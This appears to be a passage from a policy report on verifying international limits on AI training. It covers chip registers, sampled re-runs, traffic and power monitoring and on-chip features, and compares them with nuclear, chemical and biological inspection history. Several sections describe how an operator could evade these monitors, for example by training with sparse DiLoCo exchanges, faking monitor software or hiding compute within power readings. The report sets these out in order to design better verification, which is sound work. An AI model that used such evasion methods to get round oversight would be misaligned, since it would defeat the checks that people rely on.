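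Plan A expects governments to miss 1.5% of existing chips, which would leave about 300,000 hidden. If these were as fast as the chips in the example and could work together, they would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in less than ten days. That may be too few chips for a decisive advantage, but it would easily be enough to break this rule.

### Inspectors on site and records of computation

Inspectors could start counting chips almost immediately if governments let them in. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors visit data centres, check that the chips match the operator's declaration, and install cameras to make sure that none leave. Inspectors would then know how much computing a site can do, but not what the operator uses it for.

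Records of computation help to fill that gap. Cloud providers already log which customer used which chips and for how long, and their bills should match those logs. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes that auditors use these records to add up the FLOP each customer received, which could reveal a customer who secretly exceeded a limit. This method is much less useful if the provider is cheating too, since the provider writes the logs. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) makes the more general point that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight.

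Inspectors can test records by repeating some of the work. The most detailed design comes from Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute:

1. Devices called network taps copy the data that enters and leaves the servers.
2. The taps give inspectors a hash of the data, a short digital fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the original. The data itself stays with the operator.
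3. Inspectors later choose some of the fingerprints at random and ask for the data behind them.
4. The operator sends that data into a sealed room inside the data centre. Three separate sets of computers, one trusted by the operator, one by the inspectors and one by a third party, repeat the work.
5. If all three agree, a short answer leaves the room, such as whether the job matched its description. Both sides see the answer and nothing else.

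Random sampling makes this checking practical. If a share *p* of the recorded work is false, *n* random samples will include at least one false piece with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A forbidden run would take up 7.9% of the yearly computing at the site with 100,000 chips, so inspectors would need 37 samples for a 95% chance of picking part of it. At the site with a million chips, they would need 377. Cankaya similarly expects useful audits to need hundreds to thousands of checks.

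This calculation assumes that the records cover all the work and that a re-run always exposes a false record, but neither is guaranteed. A hidden job that sends nothing past a tap leaves no record to sample. To make such jobs harder, inspectors could order the operator to fill a server's memory with random data and then ask for pieces of it at unpredictable moments. A server secretly holding a model wouldn't have room for all the random data and would answer wrongly or too slowly. The test takes tens of minutes for ordinary memory and hours for storage drives, and the server can't do its normal work during that time.

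Re-runs also have to reproduce the original result exactly. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the answer slightly. The operator would need to record the type of chip, the exact model and software, how the work was divided among chips, and how many requests the chips processed together. Even then, a hardware fault could look like cheating. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree in advance how they would investigate a mismatch, since treating every error as a violation would soon destroy the agreement.

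The sealed room is the main danger to secrets. Its computers handle model weights and customers' data, and some come from a rival state, so even a very small leak could matter. An operator could instead use a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method for proving a statement about a computation without revealing the data. These proofs are still slow. Cankaya cites a system that needed 803 seconds on one A100 to prove how a 13-billion-parameter model processed 2,048 tokens, or pieces of text. At that speed, one chip could complete about 107 proofs a day. That might be enough for sampling at a small site, but leading models are far larger.

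Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10% as much as the equipment it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya says that taps between a data centre and the outside world should cost less than 0.01% as much as the site. Taps on the much busier connections inside the data centre are harder.

Pilot verification systems now exist or are under construction. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a system to re-run work on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to its paper *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. A treaty would require a system that can resist a determined cheat, and Amodo has not yet shown that its system can.

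### Network traffic and power

Inspectors may be able to tell training from ordinary use without reading any data. When a company trains a large model, it usually divides the work among many copies, which must repeatedly exchange updates. When customers use a finished model, each copy can answer on its own. A limit on traffic between groups of chips would therefore greatly slow large training runs but barely affect service to customers.

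Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, built a small version of this system with four A100s in two servers. Training sent at least a gigabyte a second between the servers, while answering text requests sent about ten kilobytes a second, roughly 100,000 times less. Image generation, the heaviest legitimate use they tested, peaked at about 700 kilobytes a second, below their limit of one megabyte a second.

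They then tried to evade the monitor with DiLoCo, a training method that lets each server work alone for long periods. The servers exchanged results only once every 500 steps, which cut total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The monitor still detected the attempt because each exchange produced a burst of 150 to 200 megabytes a second.

The limit would be even more effective against a large model. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that each copy of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, would have to send about 1.34 terabytes in every exchange. At one megabyte a second, that would take more than 15 days. Even if the copies exchanged results only once every 500 ten-second steps, they would work for 83 minutes and then wait more than two weeks. Anyone cheating would have to cut traffic several hundredfold or accept a much slower run.

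A real operator could defeat the prototype more simply by changing its software. The monitor ran on the operator's own machines, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin concede that an average developer could fake its reports. The method also works less well for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and learns from the successful attempts. Most of that work is running the model, so it looks much like ordinary use. Because developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning, a traffic limit might miss some of their most important training.

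Electricity use is harder for an operator to fake, because inspectors can put their own meter on the supply. But the energy used per operation varies with the number format, the voltage and even the values the chip multiplies. Inspectors therefore have to allow for an honest operator who does the declared work inefficiently. A cheat can do the same work efficiently and use the energy saved for hidden work.

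Kimpson and colleagues measured how much hidden work could go undetected on A100 chips, as a share of what the chips could do at full speed in the declared number format. In the worst case, inspectors using power readings alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of that capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster format. A schedule designed to draw the same total energy as honest work could hide at least 41%. The upper limit fell to 5.9% if inspectors could also re-run the declared work under conditions they had observed and imposed the study's other restrictions.

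If the same proportions held at the site with 100,000 chips, power readings alone could fail to rule out 10²⁶ hidden operations in about ten days. The energy-matching schedule could hide that many in 28 days. Under the strictest conditions it would take at least 196 days, which still allows one forbidden run a year. The real danger could be smaller, because some of those operations might use numbers too imprecise for training. Even so, a power meter is useful mainly as a check on other evidence.

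### Features built into chips

Hardware could eventually do some of the inspecting. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor that would sit beside an AI chip, take snapshots of its memory and control which other chips it could work with. Tampering with the enclosure would destroy the chip. They estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years, then add it to existing chips.

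Some Nvidia chips already have a protected mode that runs only a program two parties have agreed on and keeps each party's data hidden from the other. An outside tester could use it to examine a model without seeing its weights, and could check that the company later released the same model. This would help enforce a limit on capability, which counting FLOP can't do reliably. It would not help much if the tests were poor, and Scher and Thiergart think the science of testing models is at an early stage.

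States may not trust each other's chips. An American inspector can't easily prove that an advanced chip has no hidden flaw, and a Chinese operator would have the same worry about American monitoring equipment. Cankaya's design therefore relies on simple parts that both sides can examine, several independent computers, and guards who control access to the building, so that neither side has to trust a complex chip it did not make.

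### Interviews and whistleblowers

At least until AI can do all the work, a secret training run needs people to buy the chips, build the site, prepare the data and explain where the resulting model came from. Scher and Thiergart think interviews and whistleblower programmes would probably be effective, and could reveal things that meters would miss, such as an order to mislabel a computing job. These methods also work outside declared sites, where inspectors have no equipment.

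An engineer who knows whether a forbidden training run took place may also know the company's best algorithms, so an inspector from a rival state could use an interview to steal secrets. Governments could limit interviews to agreed subjects and require a witness from each side. Whistleblowers are less predictable than interviews, because a small, loyal team might never produce one and a dictatorship could punish the families of those who speak out. Smaller sites also have fewer employees who might talk.

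### How ready the methods are

The ratings below are rough judgements, on the assumption that the inspectors come from a rival state.

| Method | Readiness | Intrusiveness | Risk to trade or military secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public information and satellites | Ready for large sites | Low | Low |
| Chip register and supply-chain accounting | Feasible with manufacturers' help; weak for chips already sold | Moderate | Moderate, since it shows who has how much computing |
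| Counting chips on site, with cameras | Ready once states admit inspectors | High | Moderate |
| Usage logs and bills | Ready, but easy to falsify | Moderate | Moderate, especially for customers |
| Sampled re-runs | Early pilots | High | High until the sealed room proves secure |
| Limits on network traffic | Tested on four chips; needs secure equipment | Moderate | Low |
| Power meters | Measured on A100s; weak alone | Low | Low |
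| Features built into chips | Partly available; not secure against states | Moderate | High if the feature has a hidden flaw |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Ready | High | High |

No method ready today reliably shows what a large site has been computing. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (July 2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules about computing in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. States would need to install monitoring hardware and build a data centre that both sides had checked, where they could examine sensitive records without exposing them. Detailed rules for AI in weapons would remain very hard to verify, because the devices move around and armies would not want anyone to inspect them.

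Harack and colleagues deliberately made pessimistic assumptions: that developers could train across scattered sites with little loss, that algorithms might improve quickly, and that armies and spies would use AI for work they could not reveal. This makes their optimism about data centres more convincing, but five years is a long time when the leading companies can pass the threshold in a few days.

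They also judged that states could already verify an agreement to pool AI resources, because an international organisation normally gives its members enough information to see how it uses shared resources. One advantage of a joint project is therefore that members can monitor it from within more easily than they can inspect a rival's project.

### Why verification gets harder

Better algorithms would also undermine this limit. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite in their draft treaty, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take about 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three years. A site with 10,000 chips could train it in 11 days instead of 289, and 370 chips could do it in 289 days. The limit would have to fall as well, and inspectors would have to look for sites far too small for satellites to find reliably. For this reason, Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search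 for hidden chips to fail before any other part of the system. Monitoring known chips becomes more expensive as the threshold falls, but it remains possible.

Spreading a training run across many sites has a similar effect, since each site can look too small to matter. A good chip register would help, because it would count the chips wherever they were. Limits on traffic between sites would also help, at least until someone found a way to train with much less communication.

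The difficulty of telling training from use may become the most serious limit on inspection, because developers now use finished models to speed up their research. To restrict that use, inspectors would have to know which model was running and what people were using it for. Cankaya's system could in principle show both, because it would record the model's inputs and outputs. AI reviewers in the sealed room would then have to decide whether the work broke the rules, and a cheat could try to fool them.

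In a discussion of *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, Cankaya suggests checking first how companies use their models, and relying on audits of finished models until checks on training are ready. That order would suit the current danger from automated research but also bring inspectors closest to business and military secrets.

If serious doubt about a known site remained, the operator could still switch the chips off, as the 2025 draft treaty would require. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this reliable because cutting the power shuts down a whole site and inspectors can confirm that it stays off. A government would be reluctant to keep a site off for long, particularly if hospitals and companies depended on it.

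### The trial that would teach the most

Most of these results come from researchers who tested their own systems against simple forms of cheating. The biggest gap is the lack of a test in which skilled attackers try to defeat a complete system in a working data centre.

Lucid Computing, a start-up that develops verification technology, describes a trial with 16 H100s at a government-funded research institute in *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*. Lucid's system is meant to establish where the chips are, what work they do and which model they run. The institute's experts will attack the system without showing Lucid their plan in advance. They will try, among other things, to fake the power readings and smuggle data out through hidden channels, and they will publish the results even if the system fails. Lucid hopes to finish within 18 months.

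One of Lucid's targets is to estimate computing from power use to within 10%. That would be useful, but a 10% error is too large for the site with 100,000 chips, where a forbidden run takes up only 7.9% of the year's computing. Lucid says the system is not good enough for a treaty and that nobody has solved the problem of scaling it to 100,000 chips. It also cites Amodo's review of the field, which found that work on securing the computers for re-runs is not on track and that nobody has begun attacking them to test their security.

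A larger joint trial would change the assessment most. American and Chinese engineers could together equip a data centre with a few thousand chips, much as American and Soviet scientists jointly measured nuclear explosions in 1988. In some months, but not others, an attacking team from one side would hide a training run that used about 8% of the site's computing. That is the proportion inspectors would have to detect in a year at a site with 100,000 chips. Inspectors from the other side would not know which months included a hidden run, and a separate team would try to steal a planted secret through the inspection equipment.

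If the inspectors found nearly all the hidden runs, raised few false alarms and learned nothing about the secret, governments could set limits on training with some confidence that known sites would comply. If the attackers repeatedly succeeded, a treaty could limit large sites only by restricting how many chips they had or switching some of them off. The trial would not show how many chips a country might be hiding elsewhere.

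## What inspection has achieved in nuclear, chemical and biological arms control

No inspector has yet tried to catch a government hiding an AI training run. But inspectors have monitored nuclear plants since the early 1960s and chemical plants since 1997, and some of the states they dealt with were cheating. Biological weapons have never had a standing inspectorate, so the history of biological arms control gives some idea of what happens without one.

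| | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectorate | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | None |
| Staff | 848 in safeguards (2023) | About 500, including about 100 inspectors | About four, none of them inspectors |
| Yearly budget | €190 million for safeguards (2023) | Roughly €80–90 million | Roughly $2 million |
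| Inspections | About 3,000 a year | 241 industry inspections a year before the pandemic | None |
| Main detections | North Korea's false declaration; undeclared material in Iran | Gaps in Syria's declaration; Syrian chemical attacks | None |
| Main failures | Missed Iraq's programme before 1991; lost track of Iran's enriched uranium in 2025 | Syria kept and used chemical weapons after joining | Soviet programme continued for nearly two decades |

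### Counting nuclear material

The IAEA checks nuclear material much as an auditor checks cash. Each plant keeps accounts, and inspectors compare them with their own measurements:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A plant that starts the year with 500 kg of uranium, receives 300 kg and ships 280 kg should have 520 kg left. If inspectors find 517 kg, 3 kg is unaccounted for. It may be stuck in the pipes, or the scales may be slightly wrong, so inspectors ask whether ordinary measurement error could explain the gap. Between visits, cameras and seals help show whether anyone has moved the material.

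The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines a "significant quantity" of nuclear material as roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make a bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 (the form that sustains a chain reaction) in highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* gives the aim as "timely detection" of any diversion of such amounts, and deterrence through the risk of early discovery. The IAEA (2025) aims to detect a diversion of highly enriched uranium within one month. It allows three months for spent reactor fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium, because these need more processing before use in a bomb.

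Large plants are the hardest to check. If a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and the measurements are uncertain by 1%, the accounts could be wrong by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The largest data centres would pose the same problem for AI inspectors.

In 2023, IAEA safeguards staff carried out 3,136 verifications in the field and were responsible for 235,939 significant quantities of nuclear material at 1,367 sites, according to the IAEA. This work cost €190 million, including €28 million from extra contributions. Anthropic spent about as much as that total on research computing every four days in the first half of 2026. The IAEA's workload in 2025 was similar, with nearly 3,000 verifications in 191 states, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). But the IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities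 for Nuclear Verification* (2026) describes strained budgets and a growing reliance on voluntary contributions to develop new methods.

The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) explains that agency staff estimate how long a state would need to complete each route to a bomb. They give the most attention to short routes and those that use sensitive material, and they class any route of two years or less as "near term".

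### Material that a state does not declare

Checking a state's accounts of its nuclear material can't reveal material that the state left out of them. Before 1991 inspectors regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear research centre and reported nothing wrong, because they saw only the material and buildings that Iraq had declared. After the Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers discovered a secret enrichment programme that had employed thousands of people, some of them at the same site.

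The agency's members responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol. A state that accepts it must declare much more, including research and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit undeclared places at short notice and take swabs, which may pick up particles of uranium or plutonium that reveal hidden work.

The difference affects how much the agency can conclude. For 2023, it found that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 74 states, but for another 107 it could conclude this only about the material they had declared.

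States can refuse the protocol. By June 2025, 144 states had brought it into force and 47 with safeguards agreements had not. *Saudi Arabia preparing to grant IAEA more intrusive powers, Grossi says* (Murphy, 2026) reports that a planned American deal would let Saudi Arabia enrich uranium without signing the protocol, although the kingdom is preparing to grant the IAEA similar powers over its most sensitive activities.

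### North Korea and Iran

Inspectors quickly caught North Korea misreporting its plutonium production. In 1992 it told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion, but samples from its plant showed that it had done so at least three times. When the agency asked to inspect two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused and threatened to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It froze its main plants in 1994 under an agreement with the United States, but expelled the inspectors in 2002, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Inspectors last worked there in 2009, and the IAEA's *Safeguards in 2025* lists being ready to return "if and when requested" as one of the agency's goals.

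In Iran, inspection achieved more before it broke down. After Iranian dissidents revealed secret nuclear work in 2002, IAEA inspectors confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations. The IAEA can't punish a state, so it referred the case to the UN Security Council, and sanctions helped produce the nuclear deal of 2015. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) recounts that Iran accepted extensive inspections in return for sanctions relief, but that the United States withdrew in 2018. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2021. Even so, the IAEA concluded in 2025 that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three places.

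On 12 June 2025 Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities that day, and the United States later joined the attacks. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

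The agency also lost track of Iran's most highly enriched uranium. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports the agency's estimate that Iran had 440.9 kg on the day the bombing began. At 60% enrichment, that would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The agency is supposed to be able to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a month, but after 17 months it still could not say where the stockpile was.

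IAEA inspectors returned to many undamaged sites in Iran after a September 2025 agreement in Cairo. The agency stopped those visits in February 2026 because of new military strikes, and then inspected only the Bushehr power plant, according to Geo News (2026). Bernama's *IAEA Chief Says US-Iran Deal Grants Agency Access to Iranian Nuclear Sites* (2026) reported that a June memorandum between Washington and Tehran put the agency in charge of supervising Iran's nuclear commitments. Yet Bushehr was still the only site inspectors visited in the quarter before the agency's November board meeting.

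At that meeting the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said that nothing technical prevented inspectors from returning (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). Iran still has a legal duty to admit inspectors despite the attacks, but a government that expects another attack may fear that inspectors' findings will help its enemies choose targets.

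Bombing wrecked Iran's enrichment plants but left outsiders knowing less about its uranium. AI agreements that combine inspection with a threat of force, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2025 draft treaty, could run into the same problem. A government could move copies of model weights out of a threatened data centre far more easily than it could move uranium.

### Chemical weapons

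The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons for all its members. Eight states together declared about 72,300 tonnes of chemical agents, and inspectors monitored their destruction. The United States destroyed the last declared stocks in July 2023, eleven years after the extended deadline. No other inspectorate has overseen the elimination of such a large declared arsenal.

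The OPCW also checks that industry is not making new weapons. Members declare plants that produce or use listed chemicals above certain amounts, with the strictest limits on nerve agents such as sarin. About 5,000 plants are open to inspection. At the pre-pandemic rate of 241 visits a year, inspectors would visit the average plant about once every 20 years, though they visit the most dangerous plants much more often.

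The Chemical Weapons Convention provides challenge inspections for suspicions that routine visits cannot settle. Any member can request one anywhere in another member's territory, and the suspected state may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if 31 members vote against it. The 2025 draft treaty on AI, by contrast, would allow a challenge inspection only if both the United States and China agreed.

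The inspected state can protect secrets through managed access. It may cover equipment, log off computers, put away papers, or let inspectors pick rooms at random instead of seeing them all. It can also limit the analysis of samples to chemicals relevant to the convention. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying. American chemical companies helped develop the inspection rules and supported the convention.

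No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection in the convention's 29 years. An accuser might have to reveal intelligence and could expect an accusation in return. It might also be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing. That could happen even if the accused state were guilty, because up to 108 hours can pass between the inspectors' arrival in the country and their entry to the site. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, add that states don't use such powers when a great power protects the suspect. They suggest that unusual computing activity should trigger AI inspections automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation.

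Syria has been the convention's most severe test. It joined in 2013 after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened to strike. Within a year, despite a civil war, Syria had handed over about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. But inspectors soon noticed gaps in its declaration, and OPCW investigators later found that Syrian forces had attacked with sarin in 2017. They found that Syrian forces had used chlorine too, which countries may legally own because they need it to treat water.

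OPCW members suspended some of Syria's rights in the organization in 2021, but stricter enforcement failed in the Security Council, where Russia supported Syria, as Wasil notes. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the OPCW estimated that Syria might have more than 100 chemical weapons sites, compared with the 27 that Assad's government had declared. The new authorities have also cooperated with nuclear inspectors, and in August 2026 they agreed on steps to settle outstanding issues (Hadawe, 2026, *Syria, IAEA agree on steps to resolve outstanding safeguards issues*).

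### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also bans a class of weapons, but it has no inspectors. The United States had already given up its biological weapons and thought them of little military use, while the Soviet Union opposed inspections on its territory. Checking compliance also looked nearly impossible, because anyone with a small sample of a microbe can grow more of it in equipment that also makes vaccines, then quickly destroy the evidence. A member that suspects another can complain to the Security Council, where the suspect may have a veto.

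The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. Tens of thousands of people worked on it, many for a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Russia admitted to it in 1992.

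This history gives reason to doubt that whistleblowers would expose a secret AI project in time. A defector revealed the programme only after it had employed a huge number of people for about 15 years. A secret AI project could be much smaller and would need far less time.

In the 1990s members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations, visits to laboratories and short-notice investigations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that the inspections would miss cheats and expose biodefence work and companies' secrets. American drug companies had objected to routine visits. Supporters replied that even imperfect inspections would make cheating riskier, but the negotiations collapsed. In September 2025 President Trump proposed an AI-based verification system for the convention.

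Iraq's case suggests that biological inspection can sometimes work. In the 1990s, UN inspectors with much greater powers than the protocol would have given found that Iraq had imported nearly 40 tonnes of growth medium, the material in which laboratories grow bacteria. Its hospitals could have used only a tiny fraction of that. Iraq could not explain the rest, and in 1995 it admitted that it had made biological weapons. The inspectors could not count the bacteria themselves, so they counted the material needed to grow them. A chip register would similarly track the chips that frontier AI needs.

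### How rivals tested their methods together

Rival governments can test an inspection method before they have to rely on it. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but for years they disagreed about how to measure the explosions. American officials wanted to place a cable in a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and the speed at which the cable shortens shows the explosion's power. Soviet officials preferred to measure ground tremors from far away, which was less intrusive.

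In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country exploded a bomb at its own test site, in Nevada in August and in Kazakhstan in September, while scientists from both sides measured the explosion using both methods. The results helped them allow for differences in rock between the two sites, which affect the tremors. The governments then agreed on rules that included both methods, and the treaty took effect in December 1990, sixteen years after they had signed it.

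The two governments carried out the experiment within a year of agreeing to it, which is encouraging for a joint AI trial. But they already wanted the limit to work, and neither side tried to hide an explosion, so the experiment was an easier test than an AI trial with hidden training runs would be.

### What 99 mechanisms have in common

Andersson Sundén and colleagues looked for patterns across a much larger group of agreements. They used a database from Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, which contains 99 mechanisms for checking compliance in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. They sorted the inspectors into three types: the parties themselves, a new organisation set up by the treaty, or an existing organisation. They then compared how often different treaties used each type, and reached three findings:

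- Treaties between two countries use the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time. Treaties among many countries use an institution's inspectors 47.4% of the time, compared with 4.9% for treaties between two.
- All ten clauses that protect countries' own surveillance, such as satellites, from interference are in two-country treaties. So are all seven bans on concealment.
- Institutional inspectors use remote monitoring, such as cameras, eight to nine times as often as inspectors sent by the parties.

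They conclude that an AI treaty among many countries needs its own inspectorate, which should monitor computing continuously and send inspectors when something looks wrong. The data only partly support this, because they record what negotiators put into treaties, not whether those provisions worked. Many of the 99 mechanisms also come from the same treaties, so they are not independent cases.

A two-country arrangement may suit AI better than the analysis implies, since almost all frontier developers are American or Chinese. Under a 1987 missile treaty, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years and checked every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Similar teams could count chips as they entered and left a data centre. But other countries would have to trust what the United States and China told them.

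### Where AI fits

| | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What inspectors can count | Uranium and plutonium | Listed chemicals | Equipment and supplies, but hardly the microbes | Chips, but not algorithms or copies of weights |
| Peaceful uses | Electricity and medicine | Few for nerve agents; many for other chemicals | Medicine and research | Almost every industry |
| Pace of change | Slow | Slow | Fast | Very fast |
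| Who holds the main secrets | Governments and some companies | Companies and armies | Companies, laboratories and armies | A few companies, and increasingly governments |

Chips are about as easy to count as uranium, but a company can break a rule without moving its chips out of the building. Inspectors would also have much less time to catch a violation. Detecting a diversion of highly enriched uranium within a month is soon enough, but the largest AI sites could finish a forbidden training run in days.

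A finished model is more like a microbe, since anyone who has the weights can copy it. If better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips a dangerous model needs, AI inspection will become less like nuclear inspection and more like biological inspection. This is a strong reason to set up a chip register early, while inspectors can still find most of the computing that matters.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues think dual use is a harder problem for AI than for chemical weapons, because sarin has no civilian use, while the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. The contrast is less sharp for chlorine, an industrial chemical that Syria used as a weapon. But they are right that AI inspectors would have to judge how dangerous a capability is, which no laboratory test can settle the way a test can confirm the presence of sarin.

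The chemical inspection rules of 1997 still largely work, but rules for AI would need constant revision because, according to the same analysis, AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. Madden (2026) explains in *IAEA's non-proliferation safeguards and industry's role* that the IAEA asks designers of new reactors to plan for inspection from the start. AI companies could plan for inspection in the same way when they design new data centres, which would be cheaper than adding equipment later.

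Protecting secrets may be the hardest part of inspection. The IAEA's statute, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), forbids staff to disclose industrial secrets. A chemical company can prove that a tank contains no nerve agent without explaining how its products work, but an AI company might have to show inspectors its training methods, the secrets its rivals most want. Those rivals could also hire the inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put nuclear and chemical inspectors' pay at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

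### Five states that kept the bomb

The nuclear regime slowed the spread of the bomb but did not disarm the states that already had it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, opened for signature in 1968, recognises five weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to build nuclear weapons and must accept inspection of all their nuclear material in peaceful use. In return, the five promise to help share peaceful nuclear technology and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

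Inspection is equally one-sided. The IAEA inspects the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty only at selected facilities they have offered. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty and accept safeguards only on particular items, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The agency's statute also reserves board seats for the members most advanced in nuclear technology, and each of the five can veto enforcement in the Security Council.

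In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. Inspectors deserve part of the credit, along with alliances that made a national bomb seem unnecessary. But the United States and Russia still own nearly nine-tenths of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, and the inspection regime has not given other countries a way to check their power.

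Under an AI agreement modelled on the nuclear treaty, inspectors would check the followers and leave the leaders largely alone. The treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that tested a bomb before 1967, so China, which first tested in 1964, qualifies and India, which first tested in 1974, does not. If companies and governments expected a similar cut-off for AI, they would have a strong reason to hurry, which could speed up the race before the agreement took effect.

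The Chemical Weapons Convention applies the same rules to all its members, and it required the United States and Russia to destroy the world's two largest declared stockpiles. Powerful states can therefore accept equal rules. But their armies had little use for chemical weapons by then, whereas those armies are increasingly interested in AI.

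## What joint ownership has achieved in atomic energy, physics, satellites and genomics

Inspection leaves a technology with its owners. Since 1945 governments have also tried owning important technologies jointly, or paying for them with public and charitable money so that no company could own them. Five attempts are well enough documented to compare: a plan for atomic energy that never took effect, a uranium company, a physics laboratory, a satellite network and the sequencing of the human genome. The comparison covers whether each arrangement prevented a monopoly and kept pace with rivals, who actually controlled it, and what made it possible.

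### Why the atomic planners rejected inspection alone

In January 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and its government wanted a plan for international control. A State Department committee under Dean Acheson turned to consultants including David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. They first tried to design an inspection system. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, available from Atomic Archive, explains why they gave up on inspection as the main safeguard.

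Making fuel for power stations requires much of the same work as making material for bombs. If every country could do that work and only promised not to build bombs, each would have to trust the others' good faith. The consultants thought that fear of a neighbour's secret programme would push governments to start their own.

The consultants also doubted that an agency could find enough good inspectors. An inspector can't look for a process he has never heard of, so the agency would have to know as much as the people it was checking. They cited an estimate that one plant for enriching uranium by gaseous diffusion, a leading method of the time, would need 300 inspectors. The inspectors would have to question staff of every rank and keep track of where scientists worked. Able scientists would find the job dreary, and local people would resent foreigners with special privileges who treated them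 as suspects.

The numbers now look too pessimistic, since the International Atomic Energy Agency manages with fewer than 900 safeguards staff worldwide. But the agency leaves enrichment plants under national control, a risk the consultants would not accept.

They proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines and carry out all the dangerous work, including research on weapons. Countries could still run power stations under licence. Inspection would become much simpler. Any enrichment plant outside the authority would break the rules, so inspectors would no longer have to guess what a government meant to do with it. The authority would spread its plants across several countries so that no country would be left with all of them if the arrangement collapsed.

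The plan needed a clear line between safe and dangerous activities, and the consultants drew it partly in the wrong place because they believed the authority could "denature" nuclear fuel to make it unusable in a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that this is not technically possible.

### Baruch's version and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas. He kept the international authority but made four important changes before he presented the plan on 14 June 1946:

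- No country could use its Security Council veto to protect itself from punishment for an atomic violation.
- Violators would face swift and certain punishment, possibly including atomic attack.
- Private companies could mine and refine uranium, and the authority would own or manage only the work that threatened world security.
- The process would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, before the United States had to reveal anything comparable.

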